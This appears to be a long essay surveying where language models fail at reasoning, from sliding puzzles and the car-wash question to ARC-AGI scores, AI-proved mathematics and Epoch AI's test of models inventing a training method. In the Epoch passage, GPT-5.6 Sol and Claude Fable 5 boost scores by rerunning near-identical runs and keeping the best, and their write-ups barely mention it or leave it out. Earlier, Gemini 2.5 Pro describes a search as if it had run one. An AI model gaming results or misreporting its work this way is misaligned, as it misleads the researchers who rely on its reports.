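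The claim that training can't move the horizon rests on a single experiment. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length, and its accuracy on the longer puzzles rose by 0.9 points. Both the model and the amount of training were small. Fine-tuning on correct solutions can also fail where reinforcement learning on similar problems succeeds, as happened in the string-function experiments. Nobody seems to have tried reinforcement learning on these puzzles. The 19-to-31 range was measured and doesn't follow from the proofs about what a transformer can compute one step after another.

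## Simple questions that models get wrong

Language models can make a mistake at any step of a long plan, but they have also failed at small everyday tasks that need hardly any planning. In April 2025, Sotala collected a number of these failures in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* and argued that they were signs of a general weakness, which developers couldn't remove by fixing the tasks one at a time.

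### Sotala's list

The sliding puzzle with the vanishing piece has six pieces and three empty squares. A piece can move up, down or sideways into an empty square.

| | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle row | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom row | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

Sotala asked several models for the smallest number of moves. According to its chain of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had double-checked its solution several times, but the solution moved Snake into Flower's square. When Sotala asked about that move, Claude reworded it, but it was still illegal. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a piece diagonally. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum and described its solution as "carefully reasoned and optimized".

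The real minimum is 15 moves. Each move takes one piece one square. Sun has to travel at least 2 squares, Leaf 3, Bell 3, Snake 2, Star 2 and Flower 3, for a total of 15, so no solution can be shorter. An online solver found a 15-move solution. Claude found it too, but only after Sotala had asked a general question about method.

The list also includes several games of tic-tac-toe that o1 lost in the same way. Its opponent kept making a fork, a position with two ways to complete a line, and o1 could block only one. The games were all in one conversation, and the opponent encouraged o1 to try something new, but o1's changes seemed random. In the last game, o1 conceded when it was one move away from winning.

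Other failures came up in ordinary use. Sotala told models acting as coaches to ask exactly one question at a time, but several Claude models and every GPT model up to GPT-4o kept asking more. In a story Sotala was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet with an item in its pocket, but later in the scene she touched the item in her pocket. Claude also wrote a toddler whose thoughts were too sophisticated for that age. In a new chat, it judged the same character to be between four and seven years old, and it had no trouble rewriting the text for a younger child when Sotala asked.

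Sotala thinks models often apply a stereotyped pattern without checking that it fits, which *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* (2025) calls "sleepwalking". Sotala compares this to once thinking of playing a video game to pass the time during a power cut. The toddler example, like the sliding puzzle, is a selection failure, since the same model could do the task when Sotala asked in a different way. The jacket example looks more like an execution error, because Claude lost track of where things were. At least one item on the list may not be a failure. Claude suggested that two federal agents might pose as health inspectors. Sotala found this senseless because the agents could use their own authority, but a commenter pointed out that American immigration officers have posed as local police.

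### What a later success would prove

Sotala was certain that a little training would fix any of these failures, and expected AI companies to do this once they had read about them. Later success on the same tasks would therefore be "zero evidence" that models were approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle new problems about as flexibly as people do. Sotala considered the failures strong evidence that models weren't approaching AGI, because they had already trained on plenty of similar tasks and still failed.

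If failing a simple new task is evidence that a model generalises badly, then passing it under the same conditions must be at least some evidence that the model generalises well, so test results can count against the argument as well as for it. Suppose a model that generalises well passes such a task 90% of the time, and one that generalises badly passes 50% of the time. A failure then favours bad generalisation by 5 to 1 (50% against 10%), and a pass favours good generalisation by 1.8 to 1 (90% against 50%). One pass is weak evidence, but ten passes on unrelated tasks would favour good generalisation by more than 350 to 1.

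If developers train on a published task, both kinds of model will pass it, and a pass will mean almost nothing. So Sotala is right about the published list, but the argument doesn't extend to new tasks that developers haven't trained models on. In the discussion, Sotala gave a testable version of the prediction: models will learn everything on the list and still show puzzling deficiencies in other important tasks. To test this, someone would need to write new lists regularly, keep them secret until the test, and see whether the failure rate falls. They would also have to count successes, because a list of only failures, like Sotala's and most others, cannot show how common failures are.

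The sliding puzzle was a fair test for some models, because they solved it before anyone could have trained them on Sotala's post. Commenters reported that o1, which was already several months old, and the newer o3 each solved it by writing a search program. Both models chose the right method without a hint, which the models in Sotala's tests had failed to do. Another commenter got the right answer from o4-mini on the day OpenAI released it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose the right method but had no program to run. It described the search in detail, as if it had carried it out, and reported 23 moves.

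One commenter tried the puzzle under roughly the same conditions as a model, writing text without drawing, copying or deleting, and made many of the same errors. The commenter tried to move Star into a square that Leaf occupied, forgot an earlier move and once confused the current position with the target. But they noticed these mistakes, went back and reached a correct solution in 15 moves. This suggests that people avoid such errors mostly by looking at the board, and that noticing an error matters more than never making one.

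Sotala was at first about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, since a longer chain of thought doesn't help a model that is heading in the wrong direction. A commenter replied that training on long chains might provide the missing feedback. Sotala then assumed that reasoning models would succeed and considered how. They could learn to check each of their instructions in turn. They could also learn to check whether what they had just written contradicted anything earlier, which would catch the jacket mistake and probably the toddler one. Sotala then lowered the 70% to at most 30%.

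This is a large concession, because it means that most of the failures on the list could be fixed by a general habit of checking, which reinforcement learning might well teach. Sotala still expected AGI to need further breakthroughs, though perhaps only one for failures of this kind, and mentioned memory as a candidate. In *Kaj's shortform feed*, Sotala distinguishes two ways of being general. Developers can train language models to do an immensely wide range of tasks, but the models don't learn widely while in use. The tic-tac-toe games are the best evidence for this on the list, because o1 had its earlier losses in its context and still didn't learn from them.

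Later reports on the same tasks are mixed. GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe in the usual way when it answered quickly. With extended reasoning, it blocked the first fork and won when a commenter tried to make another instead of playing for a draw. It also beat the same commenter at a larger, three-dimensional version of the game. At chess, o4-mini allowed a checkmate within the first six moves, while the older GPT-4o played 24 fairly good moves before it lost track of the pieces. When Claude Opus 4 was asked whether a coach had kept to a maximum of ten sentences per message, it answered that some messages broke the rule because they had fewer than ten. These are single conversations, so they can't show a trend.

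### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

This was a new question, so it is closer to the kind of test that Sotala's argument requires. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put it to 53 models through Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models. Only five answered correctly in all ten attempts. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. GPT-5.4 Mini chose walking because, it said, starting and parking a car takes longer than walking 50 metres.

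*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to salience bias, in which the stated distance outweighs an unstated requirement. In one of its examples, a model answered that the only reason to drive would be difficulty with walking. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, even though they know it was Noah's ark. Both models and people seem to give a familiar answer to a familiar question without using the knowledge that would correct it.

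A prompt can get a model to use that knowledge, but the same instructions can be much less effective inside a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short prompt that made it go through the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. The model recommended driving in all 100 trials and mentioned each time that the car had to be at the car wash. When the same instructions were included in two long prompts from a commercial product, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

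The responses to the second long prompt are odd. Seven of them mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those seven recommended driving. So the model sometimes stated the decisive fact without acting on it, and four of its six correct answers didn't mention that fact at all. (A program classified the responses by looking for set phrases, so it may have misread a few.)

### The same question with one fact changed

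A model can answer the car wash question correctly without understanding it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that it may simply have learned that driving is the safe answer. To test for this, they ask a second question without the hidden requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that understood the first question should answer "walk" to the second.

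Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs, called CORE-100, whose two versions differ by only a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the better choice, because a couch is too heavy to carry. Let *p* be how often a model picks the cautious action (driving, in the car wash example) when the requirement applies, and *q* how often it does so when the requirement is gone. Ordinary benchmarks measure only *p*, but Li and colleagues report *p* − *q*, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always picks the cautious action.

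| | Cautious action when needed (*p*) | Cautious action when not needed (*q*) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models in the study applied requirements that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement and would rank first on an ordinary benchmark, but it ranks fourth by this measure. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters. The comparison with humans is slightly unfair to the models, because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which most raters had agreed.

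The models' remaining errors were mostly on questions like the car wash one, where something has to be present at the destination. Models showed the same weakness on a larger set of 500 less carefully matched questions. Fourteen models averaged 61.5% when an object had to be present, and between 82% and 93% on four other kinds of hidden requirement, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service someone needs.

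Li and colleagues also tested how distance affects the answers of seven open models. They asked about car washes between 10 metres and 100 kilometres away and, for comparison, about coffee shops, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. For each distance they divided the probability of "walk" by the probability of "drive" and took the logarithm, which gives a score that is positive when the model prefers walking. A model that understood the requirement should have a negative score for the car wash at every distance, and the score should hardly change with distance.

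The car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop scores, but were lower by a roughly constant amount. Suppose a model scores +8 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, where positive scores favour walking. If the requirement lowers the score by 5, a car wash at the same distance scores +3, and the model answers "walk" with a probability of about 95%. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that usually answered "drive", scored just +0.9 for the nearby coffee shop. The requirement lowered its scores by about 2.5, which put the nearby car wash at around −1.6 and favoured driving. So it was right mainly because its scores favoured walking only slightly even without the requirement. The other six models switched to driving only at longer distances, which ranged from 200 metres to 3 kilometres depending on the model.

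As in Llama's addition, the answer is a sum of rough contributions, and a condition that should decide the answer is only one of them. However, the evidence is only behavioural, because Li and colleagues did not look for circuits. The models also had to answer without a chain of thought, so the experiment does not show what they would conclude after reasoning. On CORE-100, the models could reason as they normally do, and the best of them did much better.

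### Patches and general repairs

In talks in 2024, François Chollet argued that famous trick questions stop working because AI companies patch them by hand. When a question spreads online, workers write correct answers to it, and the next version of the model trains on those answers. The question then appears solved, but the model still gets a slightly different question wrong. For example, early versions of ChatGPT often answered that two kilograms of steel weigh the same as one kilogram of feathers, apparently because they had learned the answer to the classic riddle, in which the weights are equal. On Chollet's account, training on the new question would fix only that question.

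Companies pay for training examples, but this doesn't show that the examples work only as patches. Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers Kilov was answering, writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that companies employ thousands of people to give feedback on models' responses. If a repair is narrow, a model should do much better on the famous version of a question than on an obscure equivalent. It should also apply the new answer where it doesn't belong, for example by saying "drive" whenever a question mentions a car wash. The models in Li and colleagues' study did overapply requirements, but they did so across 100 everyday situations that had not gone viral, so a general habit of caution is a more likely cause than patching.

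The history of letter counting partly fits Chollet's charge. In 2024, many models answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. A model receives the word as one or a few tokens, not as letters, so it can count the letters only if it has learned the spelling. Reasoning models fixed this for words in general by spelling the word out in their chain of thought and counting the letters one at a time. But when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users found that it sometimes answered that "blueberry" contains three b's when it didn't use extended reasoning. Answers without extended reasoning had apparently improved for "strawberry" but not for "blueberry".

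The reversal curse is a clearer example of a failure that more data can fix. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They also fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that the models couldn't answer questions that began with B. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but doesn't make A more likely after B. A model can easily reverse the fact if the sentence is in its prompt, so the problem is in how it learns and stores facts rather than in recognising that the two statements are equivalent. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta showed that training on text in both normal and reversed order largely removes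 the problem. Although targeted, this repair covers every fact in the training text, not just those in the test.

Every model that researchers at Apple tested did substantially worse on school mathematics problems when they added irrelevant details, and even o1-preview's accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. In one of the problems, which Mitchell describes, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. The models had probably learned that every number in a school problem has a use, which is nearly always true.

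Narrow and general learning can also happen together. Sotala quotes a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. After fine-tuning, models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly but struggled with slight variations of them, which looks like memorisation. But the training also consistently improved their performance on new puzzles. So even if we find that a company trained a model on a type of question, we still don't know how much the model learned from it.

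| Failure | First report | Later result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle | 2025 | o1, o3 and o4-mini solved it (2025) | Writing and running a search program |
| Forks in tic-tac-toe | 2025 | GPT-5 with reasoning blocked the fork and won, but without it still lost (2025) | Longer reasoning |
| One question at a time | 2025 | GPT-4.5 complied in one brief test (2025) | Unclear |
| Reversed facts | 2023 | Reversed training text largely removed the failure (2024) | More varied training data |
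| Counting letters | 2024 | GPT-5 without reasoning miscounted "blueberry" (2025) | Spelling out the word |
| Irrelevant details | 2023 | o1-preview lost about 17 points (2024) | Unclear |
| Car wash | 2026 | 22 of 35 models said walk; the best did well on similar questions (2026) | Structured prompts, but not reliably |

The models that multiplied 20-digit numbers in October 2026 are newer than any in this table, so a failure listed here without a complete repair may no longer occur. *Opus 4.6's Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild* describes basic errors that one user kept seeing in real work, even though other AI agents checked the model, but that model is also older, from early 2026. The repairs that worked best changed either how models work through a problem or the training data for a whole class of facts, and neither kind required a new architecture.

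### Jagged intelligence

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* sorts failures into three classes. Fundamental failures affect many kinds of task and usually come from the architecture. Application-specific limitations affect one area, such as reasoning about other people's beliefs. Robustness issues are cases where a small change in wording changes the answer. The classes overlap, since the survey counts cognitive biases as fundamental failures that also show up as robustness issues.

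"Fundamental" is too strong for many of the failures in the first class. The survey gives three causes for models' biases. One is architectural: at each position, a transformer can use only the text before it, so the order of information matters. The other two are biases in human writing and biases in the people who rate models' answers during training, and developers could change both without changing the architecture. The survey also reports that GPT-3 failed most tests of reasoning about beliefs, while GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard ones, though small changes to the tests still cause errors. All of these models are transformers, so failures like these are not limits on what a transformer can compute. Showing that any of the other failures are such limits would require a proof.

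Mitchell calls this pattern "jagged intelligence", a popular term for systems doing very well on some problems and failing on others that look similar. She argues that it arises because the systems learn by predicting text, without a body, curiosity or aims of their own, and that whatever models of the world they have are unlike ours. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

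In The Yale Review, Mitchell contrasts this jaggedness with people, for whom one skill often predicts similar ones. Jaggedness is compatible with the strong correlations between benchmark scores. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on mathematics and 40, 30 and 20 on trick questions. The correlation is perfect, yet every model is 50 points worse at trick questions. The correlation measures how scores vary together across models, so it doesn't reveal the gap within each one. People also judge which problems are similar by human standards, so a system with different strengths would look jagged to us even if its abilities were no more uneven than our own.

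Mitchell's advice on testing holds whichever explanation is right. She describes a neural network from a 2018 study that classified skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting rulers in the photographs, which doctors had more often placed next to malignant lesions. Psychologists who study babies and animals have spent decades designing controls for this sort of mistake. Li and colleagues' paired questions are such a control, and change the ranking of the models even though every question is easy.

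## Unfamiliar problems: ARC-AGI and research tasks

Answering the car wash question requires only facts and procedures a model already has. But the patchwork view also has to explain where a new procedure comes from when a problem needs one that nobody has supplied. Ordinary test scores can't show whether a model can work out a new procedure, because it may score well either by learning quickly or by having practised a lot.

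### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, who later complained that companies patch trick questions by hand, drew this distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He called skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". With enough built-in knowledge or enough practice games, a developer can produce any amount of skill at chess, and the resulting program may be useless at draughts. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. Without its weighting terms, his formula is roughly

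intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant practice it has had since. If two programs learn the same game equally well, but one needed ten times as much knowledge and practice, that one scores a tenth as much. The exact formula measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that do certain jobs. Nobody can compute such lengths in general, so Chollet also wrote a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1.

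Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules assume only very basic knowledge of objects and shapes. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, requires more steps. In one public example, part of the grid contains a key made of small coloured shapes with different numbers of holes, and the rest contains larger shapes that are all one colour. The solver has to recolour each large shape to match the key shape with the same number of holes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that people take about five minutes on a typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

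ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but has to discover what the controls do and how to win. In the public game ls20, some keys move a block around a maze. A corner of the screen shows a small pattern, and a door in the maze shows another. Moving the block over a certain tile rotates the pattern in the corner, and the level ends when the block reaches the door while the two patterns match. The player has a limited number of moves, and later levels add other ways to change the pattern.

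The designers tried to make every game require its own solution. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. They also had random players take up to a million steps, to make sure that luck alone wouldn't win any level after the first. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who finished the same level. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model loses points for trying every option but not for thinking longer.

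### Scores from May 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' paper on that test. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, although people could solve every game in it.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
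| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 79% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its report on GPT-6 Astra. The standard-setup scores for the two November models come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Results* also lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 without naming the setup, which was presumably adapted.

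Models may have reached 90% on ARC-AGI-2 mainly through practice. As the ARC Prize Foundation describes it, a model could write similar puzzles and solve them, a program would check the answers, and the model would train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, very little in the real test would be unfamiliar. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. One clue is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of bare numbers and no mention of ARC, called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the test uses for those numbers.

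The scores of cheaper models fit this explanation. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.8%. Models that were good at learning new rules in general probably wouldn't do so much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games, unless the games' length is the problem.

### What the adapted setup supplied

Length was a large part of the trouble. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined why GPT-5.6 Sol was so bad at simple games when it had settled long-standing open problems in mathematics. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The setup also deleted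 the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most 42 screens.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and the model continues from the summary. On the public games, this raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same scale.

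The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize replied that it gives every model the same setup to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard setup and an adapted one. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on reasoning effort, when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the adapted setup, which kept its reasoning and used compaction, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level.

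The adapted setup added only access to the model's own earlier thinking, and supplied no rules, hints or tools. GPT-6 Astra was therefore capable of working out nearly all the games it had failed under the standard setup. It probably failed them because it no longer had what it had learned when it chose its next action. This resembles the selection failure on the sliding puzzle, except that here the model chose badly what to write down.

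One odd result supports this explanation. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% under the standard setup, twice its score at low effort, perhaps because it did more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the standard setup keeps.

Memory can't explain every low score. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored far below perfect on the public games with both settings on, so it must have lacked something else that GPT-6 Astra had two months later.

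### Programs for a maze with guards

GPT-6 Astra's notes are the best evidence that it builds procedures while it plays. In the game s5i5, the player clicks controls to stretch, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. Astra invented a shorthand for the game and used it to write plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which has three steps. Claude Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra and worked out its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

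In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat, one that modelled the patrols and one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The model thus assembled a small patchwork of specialised procedures for a single game.

Astra also learned from few actions. At its highest effort in the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. However, a run at that setting cost about $17,000, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

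This is only part of the answer by Chollet's definition, because his formula also divides by everything a system knew and practised beforehand. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes within a game. OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of invented games, much as the foundation suspects developers did with the grid puzzles, and outsiders can't measure how much that would have helped. Such training would have given the model a method for discovering rules, not the rules of each private game. That method is closer to Ruthenis's general algorithm than to a heuristic for mazes.

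It isn't yet clear how far such a method extends beyond games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

In its March paper, the foundation argued that models can reason well only in subjects they know, whereas human reasoning "is not bound by domain knowledge". The claim about models fits the games less well now that models can solve them. Kilov's examples of chess masters and radiologists had already cast doubt on the claim about humans.

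### New mathematics

Open mathematical problems are a much less artificial test, because nobody knows in advance which method will solve them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Of the top 300, 95 were solved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November.

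Counterexamples are a minority of the models' results, even though one is enough to refute a general claim and a computer can search for them by trying a great many combinations of known ingredients. They made up only a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives almost the same share, 21%, for the 372 problems covered by the papers that OpenAI released on a single day in October.

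The proofs do reuse known ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding his favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls those solutions deeply creative. One of the strongest results in the release restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems, seems to go further. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

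These results make it very hard to maintain that models only recombine stored templates. If a template can be as abstract as Sauer's trick, and a model can apply it where its inventor never thought to, then mathematicians mostly recombine templates too, since, as Sauer says, each is supposed to have only a few tricks.

The models still fail far more often than they succeed. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of about 9%. Mathematics also suits them unusually well, because a program can check every step of a formal proof.

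### A training method that two models didn't find

Research on AI itself gives slower and less certain feedback. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models had never seen.

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may learn only that the attempt failed. SDPO also gives the model feedback, such as the error message, which helps it better predict what the program should have contained. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model makes similar predictions without the feedback.

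Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new method that beat a strong baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains AI models) and no internet access. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training considerably. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and counting only the part of the method that was within the rules. Even this improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 reached 2%, according to the full report by Owen (2026). The summary treats this as no improvement.

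Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's score varies by about one point from run to run, following a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck. The models' transcripts show that both understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

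Much of the difficulty lay in making a known method work through noisy experiments. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, evidently from memory, without acknowledging its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original score when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

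This usefully balances the mathematical results, but it covers only one problem. If models solved research tasks like this one at the 9% rate of OpenAI's mathematical problems, two independent attempts would both fail about 82% of the time. The comparison with SDPO is also demanding, because most of researchers' failed ideas never become papers. It would help to know how human researchers do with the same baseline and computing budget, and no knowledge of SDPO.

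### Learning that lasts

Some people think the main thing models still lack is lasting learning. A model can work out the rules of ls20 within its context, but its weights don't change, so it starts the next conversation as if it had never played. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. People improve at their jobs through months of small corrections, many of which they couldn't put into words.

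If this is right, models could solve any number of separate problems and still be poor at work that depends on accumulated experience. The strongest recent evidence for the argument is the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores. Even within a single game, its notes left out much of what it had worked out. Notes covering months of varied work would presumably leave out more.

The same experiment is also the strongest evidence against it. Astra's weights stayed fixed in the adapted setup too, and it solved almost everything, including later levels that build on lessons from earlier ones. So a better memory system closed the gap, at least for these games. Written theorems also serve as a lasting memory in mathematics, so a model with fixed weights can build on a theorem that it or another model proved earlier. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's proof about which equations have solutions in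 fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, and that four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function.

Epoch AI's experiment suggests that lasting knowledge isn't the only thing missing. GPT-6 Astra apparently had SDPO in its weights and Fable 5 had it in its context, yet neither matched the human result. (Knowing about a method is not the same as having practised it, so someone who shares Patel's view could reply that the models lacked exactly the experience that makes a method work.)

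Games and theorems are also the easiest cases for a memory system, because their rules and results can fit into a few lines of text. A researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running might not fit in so little text. The obvious alternative for such knowledge is to change the model's weights. Developers do this whenever they train a new model, and GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of SDPO probably came from such training. But training a new model takes months and doesn't adapt it to one person's work.

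Faster versions exist on a small scale. In test-time training, a system adjusts its weights while it works on a problem. This was the breakthrough technique in the 2024 ARC competition, where it reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In 2025, a team from Nvidia used it with a model of 4 billion weights to win the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 24%. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* applies SDPO in the same way. A model attempts a hard problem, trains on the feedback from its failures and tries again. Because its weights hold what it learned from earlier attempts, it can continue to learn after those attempts no longer fit in its context.

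These systems adapt to one problem at a time. To accumulate skills over months, a model would also have to keep its old skills while it learned new ones. Neural networks tend to lose old skills in this situation, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have studied since the 1980s. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this, because a player gets no credit for what it remembers from other games. A better test would be a long series of games that share some hidden rules. One copy of a model could keep notes, another could use compaction and a third could update its weights. If only the copy that updated its weights needed fewer actions in the fiftieth game than in the first, that would be good evidence that memory systems are not enough.

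## Tracking a changing state: what is proved about transformers

When a model fails in experiments, only a proof can show that no amount of training would help. The best-known proofs of this kind are in *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book on an early type of neural network. A perceptron computes fixed features of a picture of black and white dots, and answers "yes" if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts only the weights. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one of its features depends on every dot.

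Suppose each feature depends on at most *k* of the *n* dots. Moving the black dots around doesn't change how many there are, so averaging the weighted sum over all rearrangements of the dots leaves every answer correct. The average is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in *m*, the number of black dots. It has to be below the threshold when *m* is 0, above it at 1, below it at 2, and so on up to *n*, so it crosses the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a given value at most *k* times, so *k* must equal *n*.

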